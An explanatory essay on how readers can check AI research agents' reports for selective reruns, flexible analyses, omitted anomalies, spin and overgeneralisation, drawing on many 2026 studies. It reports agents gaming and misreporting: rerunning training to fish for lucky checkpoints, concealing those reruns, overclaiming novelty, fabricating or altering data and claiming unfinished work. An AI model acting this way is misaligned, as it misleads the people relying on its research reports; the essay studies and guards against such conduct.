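In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested much stronger agents. Its test, InnovationEval, measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agent has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

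Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI training chip) and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

Both struggled and turned to rerunning training with nearly identical settings. Each rerun is another draw from the same distribution of scores, so the best run's expected lead grows with each one, as in the table of equal runs. According to the transcripts, both models knew the reruns would make their methods look better than they were, but went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model from different points in training).

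Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up, but only in passing and only for some of the metrics. A suspicious reader might have followed up that remark. Sol did not mention the reruns at all, so its write-up gave readers no reason to ask about them.

After Epoch's corrections, little of either agent's result remained. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training significantly, and Sol seems to have got the improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although Fable 5 reported that it had.

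Both agents also oversold the novelty of their work. They described their mechanisms in detail, even though those mechanisms did little. Their reasoning showed that they had based their methods on existing work, but they barely acknowledged it. The write-ups weren't directly untrue, Owen and Bye note, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and their write-ups had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention SDPO or say that it was building on existing work, even though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The main novelty it claimed was a change that contributed little to its score.

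Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. A reader should mark down the scores by the same amount whatever the cause, though the cause matters a great deal to whoever trains the next model.

InnovationEval covers only one research problem and a handful of agents, too few to estimate how often agents do this. In Anthropic's larger August study, resubmissions that the monitor caught made up only 1.6% of all methods, but its rules gave agents less freedom in what they reported.

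Some evidence also favours the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote papers on two research questions, and seven of 11 respondents expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or p-hack (try different analyses until one looks significant). The researchers then read the raw model calls and all the code, and were surprised to find that the agents had dropped their initial, more appealing claims and reported negative results. Two papers don't outweigh the evidence from InnovationEval, but an agenda-setter shouldn't assume that every agent selects results in its own favour. An agent may be more likely to do so when its task is to beat a number, as in InnovationEval, though neither study was designed to test that.

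Results mistaken for improvements can affect research before any human reads about them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines existing records of agents at work, including eight sessions in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the many results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far in the session, but 91% were modified or extended in later experiments. So at least three-quarters of the supposed improvements were not real but still became the basis for further work.

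In the chip design sessions, 29% of the results that agents read as improvements were real improvements. Later experiments built on 52% of the results read as improvements and 60% of those read as no improvement. The agents' verdicts seem to have mattered less there than in the speed-up task, where agents built on 20% of the results they had read as no improvement. An agent that follows its own false leads is making small decisions about what gets researched, and it may have used most of its budget on those leads by the time it writes the report.

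### When the choice of analysis changes the answer

Besides picking lucky runs, an agent can choose how to analyse a fixed set of data. Suppose some of the small model's answers in the 60-run example are garbled. The agent could count them as dishonest, drop them, or ask the model again. A statistician could defend any of these choices, and each might give a different score for change B.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate, and let them decide how to do the rest of the analysis. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The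 agents ran on four models from 2025, two versions of Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each analysis and rejected those with clear faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 (67%) passed. Even among those that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The agents used the same data to estimate the same quantity, but chose different control variables, types of regression, methods for calculating standard errors and ways of combining survey years.

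Human analysts disagree too. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 29 teams analysed the same data on referees. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. That study took a great deal of coordination, whereas an agent can produce dozens of analyses with little effort and report only one.

The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. They told a third group to look for the strongest defensible evidence for it, and a fourth to look for supporting evidence by any means and not disclose that they had done so. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was between 34 and 66 percentage points higher in the fourth group than in the group told it was probably false, depending on the dataset. Telling agents only that the hypothesis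 was probably true or probably false made a modest difference.

The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the last group, against 23% of those from agents with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, so it may have missed some of the same problems the analysts missed.

A sensible agenda-setter wouldn't write the most extreme instructions, but might ask an agent to "find evidence that change B works", which resembles the instructions to the third group. Asking whether change B works is safer, and the results suggest that also mentioning a hunch does only a little harm. Bertran and colleagues recommend disclosing the exact prompt along with the data and code, which would help readers who didn't write the prompt.

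The study may overstate how much an ordinary agent's analyses would vary, because the researchers set the models to sample words fairly randomly, partly to get a variety of analyses. But it may also understate the variation, because all the agents had the same definition of what to estimate, which an agent designing its own experiment may not have.

Detailed instructions can remove much of the variation. In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method and let them depart from it where they thought it necessary. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the choices the team had left unstated had little effect on the result of this analysis.

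Fresh seeds don't solve this problem, because if an agent's choice to drop garbled answers happens to favour change B, it will do so in the next 20 runs too. The reader needs to see how the result changes under other reasonable analyses. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of results, in what statisticians call a multiverse analysis. For the garbled answers, that would take three rows in a table.

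### Questions about runs, selection and fresh seeds

An agenda-setter should begin by asking how many runs there were, including failed, abandoned and preliminary ones. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that a single total can hide. Researchers may vary the number of samples per condition and report selectively, retry failed responses only when retrying improves the result, exclude runs by a rule they invent afterwards, or leave out pilot studies. It is therefore better to ask for separate counts of the runs that the agent started, finished, excluded and used in the report. In the example, the agent should answer that it started 60 runs and obtained 240 scores, and say how many of them contributed to the figure of 1.5.

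An agent could give a false count of its runs, but the agenda-setter can check the count against the log or, more easily, the computing bill. If a training run takes about two GPU-hours and the project used 120, five reported runs account for only about 10 of those hours. The agenda-setter can then ask the agent about the rest, which may have a good explanation, such as debugging.

The reader should next establish how the agent chose which runs to report, and whether it chose before or after seeing the test scores. "The average of all 20 seeds" is a good answer. "The version with the best validation score" is acceptable if the agent then used the test set only once. If the agent chose by test score, the reader should treat the reported figure as an upper estimate and compare it with the expected lead for that number of runs. Readers are unlikely to be able to tell how the runs were chosen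 from the finished paper alone, since an AI auditor did little better than chance at detecting such problems when Luo and colleagues gave it only the papers.

A check on which runs were reported needs precise wording. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, checks whether agents report all seeds, "not just favorable ones". For one laser physics experiment, the benchmark had to clarify that "seeds" meant random number seeds, because a seed is also a kind of laser beam. The benchmark also revised a rule about the grid of settings an agent plans to try. The first version told agents not to adjust the grid after seeing results. The new one lets them add finer steps, but they may not remove settings to hide unfavourable results, and they must disclose any change. This seems a sensible compromise, because a good researcher often wants to look more closely at an interesting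 region, and extra runs do little harm if the reader knows about them.

The most useful check is to rerun change B with fresh seeds. Five new runs would take a twelfth as much compute as the original experiment. Their average on one test set would have a standard error of 0.36 points, so a change with no effect would almost never produce a gain of 1.5 points again. Even one new run would help. If the noise is independent across the four test sets, the run's average over them would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so a gain near zero would be hard to reconcile with the page.

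*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds this check into an agent that works on aerospace control problems. The agent first tests each configuration on one seed, which takes little compute, and ranks the candidates. It then reruns the top few on new seeds and reports the average of the new runs as its headline figure, instead of the original best score.

Even with this procedure, luck can still inflate the result a little. If an agent reran three equally good candidates on five seeds each and reported the best average, the figure would still be about 0.3 points too high, given the example's standard deviation. The aerospace agent also discards any rerun whose best training loss, a measure of error on the training data, is more than twice that of the original run. This rule is meant to exclude runs that were short of computing resources, but it could also exclude runs in which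 the method failed, so a reader should ask how many reruns it removed.

Some experiments vary so much that you can learn almost nothing from a single run. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports five runs of one method for training a model to click on things on a screen. On one measure, the success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier claim about the method's limits had rested on a score of 0 out of 14, which turned out to come from the low end of this spread. The paper estimates that when results vary this much, a single-run comparison of the size usually published in the field is close to a coin flip for telling whether the method helps or hurts. Repeating runs can therefore correct a misleadingly bad result as well as a misleadingly good one.

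The number of times a lab can repeat an experiment depends on the experiment. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a comparison of agents that try to speed up the training of a small image classifier, measures each solution over 200 runs. Nobody will do that for a large language model, where even one repetition may be too expensive. The agenda-setter can then ask for repetitions at a smaller scale, but the large result still comes from a single run, and another could give a different result.

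Whoever does the reruns should decide beforehand which seeds to use and how many, or the agent could select again from the new runs. Rerunning with new seeds still uses the same test questions. If an agent has tried many methods on those questions, the winning method may work only on them, and only new questions will reveal this. New seeds also won't expose a fault that affects every run in the same way. If the new runs of change B all read the truncated test file, their results will be consistent but wrong.

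## Checking for anomalies the report leaves out

Fresh seeds may not expose a fault such as the truncated test file, so the agenda-setter also has to ask about events during the experiment that the report may omit. The most useful questions are about the kinds of events that could change the conclusion.

### How anomalies change a conclusion

| Anomaly | Effect on the conclusion | Trace in the report | Question that exposes it |
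|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or crashed runs | The surviving runs may not be typical | Unequal numbers of runs behind figures that should match | How many runs failed under each setting, and why? |
| Impossible score | The number doesn't measure what its label suggests | The score itself, for a reader who knows the limit | What would a perfect method score, and how many questions does this score cover? |
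| Departure from the plan | The result answers a different question | A simpler method or smaller dataset than the plan specified | What did you change from the plan, and when? |
| Contrary result | The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests | A row in a table that the text doesn't discuss, or nothing | Which of your results is the strongest evidence against the headline? |
| Work claimed but not done | Part of the conclusion has no evidence behind it | Usually none | Which file contains the output of this step? |

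A crash matters most when it is related to the result. If change B makes training unstable, the runs that crash may be the ones that would have scored worst. If the lowest five of 20 seeds crash, the average of the other 15 will be about 0.3 points too high, given the example's standard deviation of 0.8 points, even if change B has no effect on scores. If five runs crash because a disk is full, the average only becomes a little less precise.

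Overclaiming and hiding negative results are probably more common problems than crashes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks and used an AI judge to search the 800 resulting records for 45 kinds of failure. Engineering faults such as crashes and broken commands made up only 7.9% of the failures. In 78.1% of the records, the agent overclaimed and concealed negative results, and in 60.5% it made a claim that no run supported. An agent has to deal with a crash because it stops the work, but it can finish its report without addressing a contrary result.

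The stronger models made up results much less often. The judge found made-up results in three of 100 records for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max. The judge makes mistakes, though. On 50 records that experts had also labelled, 85% of the failures it flagged matched the experts' labels, but Fei and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each kind of failure.

### Scores above a known ceiling

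Readers who know what scores are possible can spot an impossible one from the report alone. Luo and colleagues knew exactly which scores were possible in their experiment on whether research agents peek at test data. They took their puzzle about strings of coloured shapes and, without telling the agents, reversed the correct answers to a random 20% or 30% of the test questions.

An agent that found the hidden rule would still get every reversed question wrong, so it would score 80% or 70%. A string of shapes doesn't show whether someone has reversed its answer, so no honest method can beat these scores except by luck. With 10,000 test questions, luck would typically move the score by less than half a point.

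In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% three times and 97.48% once. It got these scores without looking at the test answers. It had used a subsample of the data or generated new data, although its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. The perfect scores probably came from generated data that contained no reversed answers. A subsample is an unlikely explanation because even with only 30 questions, and a fifth of the answers reversed, a method that had found the rule would get them all right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

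Luo and colleagues had told the agents that the ceiling was the best previous result, so a reader who didn't know about the reversed answers would have thought the method beat the state of the art by 20 to 30 points, and might well have funded it.

Comparing scores with the ceiling doesn't catch every change of data. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one run it used part of the dataset and scored 71%, one point above the ceiling, a gap a reader could easily attribute to chance. In the other it generated its own data, according to the logs to speed up training or prototyping, and scored 66%, below the ceiling. A fifth altered run by The AI Scientist v2 scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%. Luo and colleagues identified seven runs with altered data across both systems, but only four had plainly impossible scores.

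An agenda-setter can create a ceiling by reversing some answers in a copy of a test set, but this makes the test less sensitive. If each question has two possible answers and 20% of the answers are reversed, a method with true accuracy a will score 0.2 + 0.6a on average, so a real improvement of one point appears as 0.6 points. The agenda-setter would need to keep the clean copy for the final measurement.

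Even without a planted ceiling, most experiments have natural limits, such as an error of zero. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, attempted four machine-learning projects with six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents still reported "successful hypothesis validation" from outputs that contained no information about the question, including a mean absolute error of exactly zero and dummy reward signals. On real data, an error of exactly zero usually means that the code compared something with itself or never ran the model, so an agenda-setter should worry about impossibly good results at least as much as bad ones.

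Scores can also be too low to support a comparison. In one of the projects, the agents tested their hypotheses even though the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Beating a baseline that doesn't work isn't evidence that the new method is good. A reader can often catch this problem by looking up what the baseline scored in earlier papers.

The fourth project shows that agents can also report failure. It tried to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) from inconsistencies in the model's answers. When the method failed, the system investigated why, and the resulting paper was one of 48 that the Agents4Science conference accepted from 254 valid submissions. But people had helped tone down overoptimistic claims during editing, so the published paper doesn't show how candid the agents would have been on their own. The models also date from 2025,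 and four projects are too few to estimate how often any of this happens.

### Departures from the plan and unfinished work

An agent can also report every number correctly but run the wrong experiment. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, the plan was to combine a learned model of an environment with a tree search that planned ahead. Training ran into computing limits after 1% of its steps, and the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method, which it described as "vastly more efficient". The change may have been sensible, but the agenda-setter would learn nothing about the tree search from the simpler method's results. A reader would need the original plan to tell from a report that the agent had abandoned the idea.

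*Into the Unknown* measured how often finished papers misdescribe the work behind them. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and specified what each would have to establish to succeed. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers with code and logs.

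The agents had internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. Their instructions included every condition the judge would check, including the rule that each number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs, so ignorance of the rules can't explain the failures.

GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times for integrity (no fabricated or unverifiable claims), completeness (all required parts present) and sufficiency (the work met the scientist's standard). To pass a check, a submission had to satisfy every item in at least three of the four judgements. No submission passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check.

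| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity items satisfied | Complete (of 15) | Met the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 54–67% | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work (a submission could fail for more than one reason). In only two did the agent type results into the code and present them as computed. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the judgements and a sample of individual claims, and found that most unsupported numbers were real but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

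A paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single item, so the 114 papers that failed weren't necessarily fraudulent. But strict grading explains only a small part of the result. If the pass mark were 90% of the items, the number of passing papers would rise from 21 to 31, and six of the nine agents would still have no passing papers.

It is harder to know how far to trust the judge, which was the same model as the best-performing agent. It judged 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them. It also agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but those judgements were about the science rather than honesty. The gap between the top three agents and the rest is probably real, though the order within the top three is less certain. The benchmark did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

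An agenda-setter who looks only at the scores may underestimate how much the completeness results matter. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate. The required records included a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work. Without them, a reader has little chance of finding a departure from the plan or a failed run.

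### Did the agent notice?

An agent may leave an anomaly out of its summary because it didn't notice the anomaly, chose not to mention it, or reported it somewhere the agenda-setter didn't look. The summary looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

*Into the Unknown* describes an agent that didn't notice a gap in its own experiments. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program that used the launch script's list to check that all the runs were complete. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. Asking the agent whether it had finished would have been useless, because it would have sincerely answered yes. The agenda-setter could have found the gap by comparing the runs with the original plan.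 The researchers found this kind of weak self-checking in 58 of the 64 agent transcripts they read.

If an agent noticed an anomaly but didn't report it, its transcript may contain a remark about it, as with the reruns that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its InnovationEval write-up. Finding no remark is weaker evidence, since models can take shortcuts that don't appear in their written reasoning. Deliberately changing the data and watching how the agent responds gives stronger evidence.

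In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) altered the datasets behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made one version of each dataset without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, then asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

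When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. They did so partly because the multiple-choice format required an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the credit agents got for the original answer fell by more than half, and their accuracy on intact data did not change. A report template can offer the same option by listing "we cannot tell" among the possible conclusions.

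When the evidence pointed to a different answer, the Claude agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict established biology, but would be expected to say so. On ten of the questions, replacing gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs in which the agents followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so they could read the evidence well enough. Their prior knowledge seems to have competed with the data, which suggests that agents are most likely to omit results that contradict something well known.

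The agents also had to state separately whether the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in only 13% of runs that kept the original answer despite reversed evidence, compared with 84% of runs that followed the evidence. So in many cases the agent had registered a problem that its answer did not reveal. It is therefore useful to add a line to a template asking, "Do the data fully support this conclusion?"

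Logs don't always show whether an agent noticed an anomaly. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed records of agents at work and found that in 68% of them, the agent gathered some evidence and then carried on without using it. Such a record doesn't show whether the agent understood what the evidence implied. The models studied were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

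An agent may also disclose the anomaly where few readers will see it. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study compared two ways of forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs. Its abstract opened by saying that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review section, the agent recognised that the neural network had barely learned anything and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a one-line comparison with a naive forecast, but it did neither. The judge found that in 82.5% of the records, an agent had identified a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged.

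Sometimes a paper's own tables show the contrary result. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a measurement that distinguishes types of particle. Four of 15 agents defended their choice with physical explanations that their own data contradicted. One of the four had earlier rejected a false hint that Eulig had planted, so checking one claim did not stop it from getting the next one wrong. Two other agents found a measurement that worked only under some conditions, and they stated those limits.

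Agenda-setters can find buried disclosures without opening the logs, by reading the whole report or asking another model to compare the abstract with the limitations and tables. Better still, they could require that any flaw serious enough to change the conclusion appear beside it. Fei and colleagues suggest that the agent's software could block a report until the agent corrects either the result or the claim. That would help only with flaws the agent had written down, and it might teach agents to write down fewer.

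### The six truncated test files

In the 60-run example, selection explains change B's gain of about 1.5 points, but the truncated test file could have produced the same gain without any selection. Suppose one of the four test sets has 400 questions, the model answers 70% of them honestly, and the truncated file contains a random 130. The model's score on those 130 would typically differ from its score on all 400 by about three points. The difference could be larger if the file kept only the first 130 questions and these happened to be easy.

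If the remaining questions raise each affected run's score by five points and all six affected runs belong to change B, its average over 20 seeds on that test set will rise by 6 ÷ 20 × 5, or 1.5 points. If two affected runs belong to each change, all three changes will appear to help by 0.5 points. In either case, an agent that honestly averaged every run would still report a false gain.

The average alone wouldn't show this, but a list of the 20 scores for change B would probably show six of them well above the rest. The exact scores could also reveal it. On 400 questions, every score must be a multiple of 0.25%, so 73.08% is impossible, but 95 correct answers out of 130 would produce it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a similar check, the GRIM test, which flags reported averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. Checking for impossible scores wouldn't work on the average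 of 20 runs, which can take many more values, or on scores rounded to whole numbers.

The simplest check is to count how many questions each of the 240 scores covers. A short script can do this from the raw outputs, and the six short files would stand out at once. The check works whether or not the agent noticed the problem, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account.

The log can then help explain the omission. If it shows that the program loaded 130 questions and the agent made no comment, the agent probably didn't notice, and the lab should make the program stop whenever a file has the wrong length. It is more worrying if the agent wrote something like "this file looks short" in the log but didn't mention it in the report, because the agent may have left out other things it knew about. If the six runs appear in a note at the end of a longer report, the agenda-setter should ask for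 such notes to go on the first page.

Repairing the result may not take much computing. If the agent saved the six trained models, it can rescore them on the full test set without retraining them. If it didn't, the agenda-setter can have the agent exclude the affected scores, as long as it excludes all six and not only the ones that make change B look worse.

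## Checking how the findings are worded

Suppose the agent rescores the six affected runs on the full test file and averages all 20 seeds for each change, so the results are now complete and correct. The agent still has to choose a sentence to put above them, and that sentence may be all a busy agenda-setter remembers.

### Three summaries of one table

The table shows each score's change from the unchanged model, in percentage points. Test set 3 contains questions about the model's own mistakes. For the last column, the agent took the highest of the 20 scores on each test set and averaged those four scores.

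| Change | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 | Test set 4 | Average | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| B | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |

Each average for a single test set has a standard error of 0.18 points, and the 12 averages vary about as much as chance alone would make them vary. The agent could put any of these sentences above the table:

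| Summary | Likely next decision |
|---|---|
| "Change B came out ahead of A and C, with best scores averaging 1.5 points above the unchanged model." | Train a larger model with change B |
| "On questions about its own mistakes, the model scored significantly higher with change B (+0.4 points, p = 0.03)." | Study why change B helps with these questions |
| "Averaged over all seeds and test sets, no change moved honesty by more than 0.1 points." | Drop all three changes and test something else |

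All three sentences are accurate, and the agent hides nothing, since the table is right below. The first sentence relies on lucky seeds, and the second reports the best of 12 comparisons. A p-value of 0.03 means that a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time if change B had no effect, but it doesn't account for the other 11 comparisons.

The third sentence is the fairest, but the agenda-setter still can't tell from it whether the experiment could have detected a useful gain. The experiment could have, because its results make an average gain of more than about half a point from change B unlikely. But someone who would be happy with a gain of 0.2 points might reasonably keep working on change B.

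### Headlines, baselines and order

Medical researchers call this kind of reporting "spin". *Overinterpretation and misreporting of prognostic factor studies in oncology* quotes Fletcher and Black's observation that authors shape readers' impressions through the analyses, results and words they choose, even though each "might be legitimate in its own right". *"Spin" in wound care research* reports that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues found spin in 68% of the abstracts of 72 papers on trials without a statistically significant main result. They wrote that spin may come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as intent, so a flattering headline doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

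The most common technique, and probably the simplest, is to describe unfavourable results in optimistic language, such as a "trend toward improvement". *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 cancer trials, and 20 of those 25 used this technique. An agent could use the same phrase for change B's average of +0.1.

The choice of baseline can make a small difference look larger. Change B scored 0.5 points higher than change C on test set 3, partly because C happened to score below the unchanged model there. The choice of unit can have a similar effect. If the unchanged model answers 70% of questions honestly, a gain of 1.5 points can also be reported as a 5% cut in dishonest answers. Both descriptions are correct, but the second sounds more impressive. An agenda-setter can ask for every comparison to be made with the unchanged model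 and reported in points.

The order of the findings also matters. If a report opens with test set 3 and doesn't mention the other three until its fourth paragraph, those three will look like exceptions. In 12 of the myeloma trials, the authors emphasised secondary results when the main one had shown no benefit. If the plan for the experiment named a main result, the report should begin with it, and a reader can check whether it does.

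### How much wording moves expert readers

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin influences experts, using 300 clinicians who had led or published trials or reviewed grants. They took published abstracts of cancer trials that had no significant main result but a favourable conclusion, and rewrote them without the spin. Half the clinicians read an original abstract, and the other half read a rewritten one. All then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

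Clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 and 2.9. The effect is modest and could be close to zero. Readers of the originals also rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment.

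For an agenda-setter, the most relevant question may be whether experts thought another trial of the treatment would be interesting. Their average answer was 4.8 with spin and 4.2 without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.061). So the study shows that wording affects experts' opinions of a result, but not whether it changes what they would study next. There is little other research on this. Of 35 reports covered by *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, only two examined how spin affects readers, and only one of those looked at actual decisions.

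The trial also didn't isolate wording completely. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of the pairs of abstracts. The original calls a breast cancer treatment "as effective as" its comparator, while the rewritten version calls it "not more effective than" the comparator. Both give the same figures, but the rewritten version adds results for deaths and time to treatment failure that the original left out. Part of the 0.71 points may therefore come from missing results.

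Other trials found both larger and smaller effects. In *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial*, Khanpara and Prakash (2021) chose an abstract because it contained a lot of spin, and gave 128 physiotherapists in India one of two versions of it. The spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.8 points. In a Japanese trial with primary care physicians, overstated conclusions had no significant effect on how beneficial the readers thought the treatment was. Every abstract in that trial clearly stated the main result. The readers and abstracts also differed between the two trials, but this is some reason to think that a clear main result protects readers from being misled by an overstated conclusion.

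Caveats may protect readers less. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014), 300 clinicians who had published trials read abstracts with or without one or two sentences on the limits of the evidence. Their confidence in the results averaged 4.4 out of 10 with the limitations and 4.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both versions kept the original favourable conclusions. The clinicians were also fairly sceptical to begin with, so they may already have assumed most of the limitations.

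In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the Japanese trial and found that physicians who had led research were better at spotting overstated conclusions. Among physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 67% of those who had led research gave it a suitably low rating for validity, compared with 49% of the others. But the experienced researchers also marked down sound conclusions, with only 50% giving those a suitably high rating, compared with about 60% of the others. They seem to have been harsher in general, and an agenda-setter who discounts every report equally will likewise throw out some good results.

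### Claims that go beyond the sample

A summary can also claim more than the experiment tested. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening, all of which an agent could apply to change B:

- **Dropping the quantity or the group.** "In 20 runs of a small model" becomes "models".
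- **Moving from past to present tense.** "Scored higher" becomes "scores higher", as though the result held everywhere.
- **Turning a finding into advice.** "Scored higher with change B" becomes "developers should use change B".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader claims. Among summaries of the same abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. For full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in a medical expert's summary of the same article.

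Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies often backfired. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. An instruction such as "keep the past tense, and name the model and the number of runs" is easier to check than "be accurate", although Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one like it.

They apply a strict standard, counting a change of tense as broadening without judging whether the evidence supports the broader claim. The newest models they tested also date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But agents still overclaim. Fei and colleagues found overclaiming in most of the research records they examined in 2026, and in InnovationEval agents oversold the novelty of their methods.

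A model that summarizes a report may repeat the report's spin. Yun and colleagues showed 22 models the abstracts from Boutron's trial. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the difference in clinicians' ratings. The models also kept the spin in their plain-language summaries, so other models rated the treatment higher after reading a summary of a spun abstract.

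Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as spun or neutral, but spin still moved its ratings more than it moved the clinicians'. Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.14 points. On a larger set of abstracts from other fields, the gap was smaller to begin with and the instruction helped less. These models are old too, but the instruction is easy to add, so anyone who has an assistant condense agents' reports might as well include it.

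### Hedging that hides the finding

Too much caution can also leave a reader without a usable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors review its work as they would a conference submission.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether researchers can break down and control a language model's "personas" by changing its weights. The second was how to detect that a model for tabular data is losing accuracy after deployment. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for model calls, and GPU time. They handled all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

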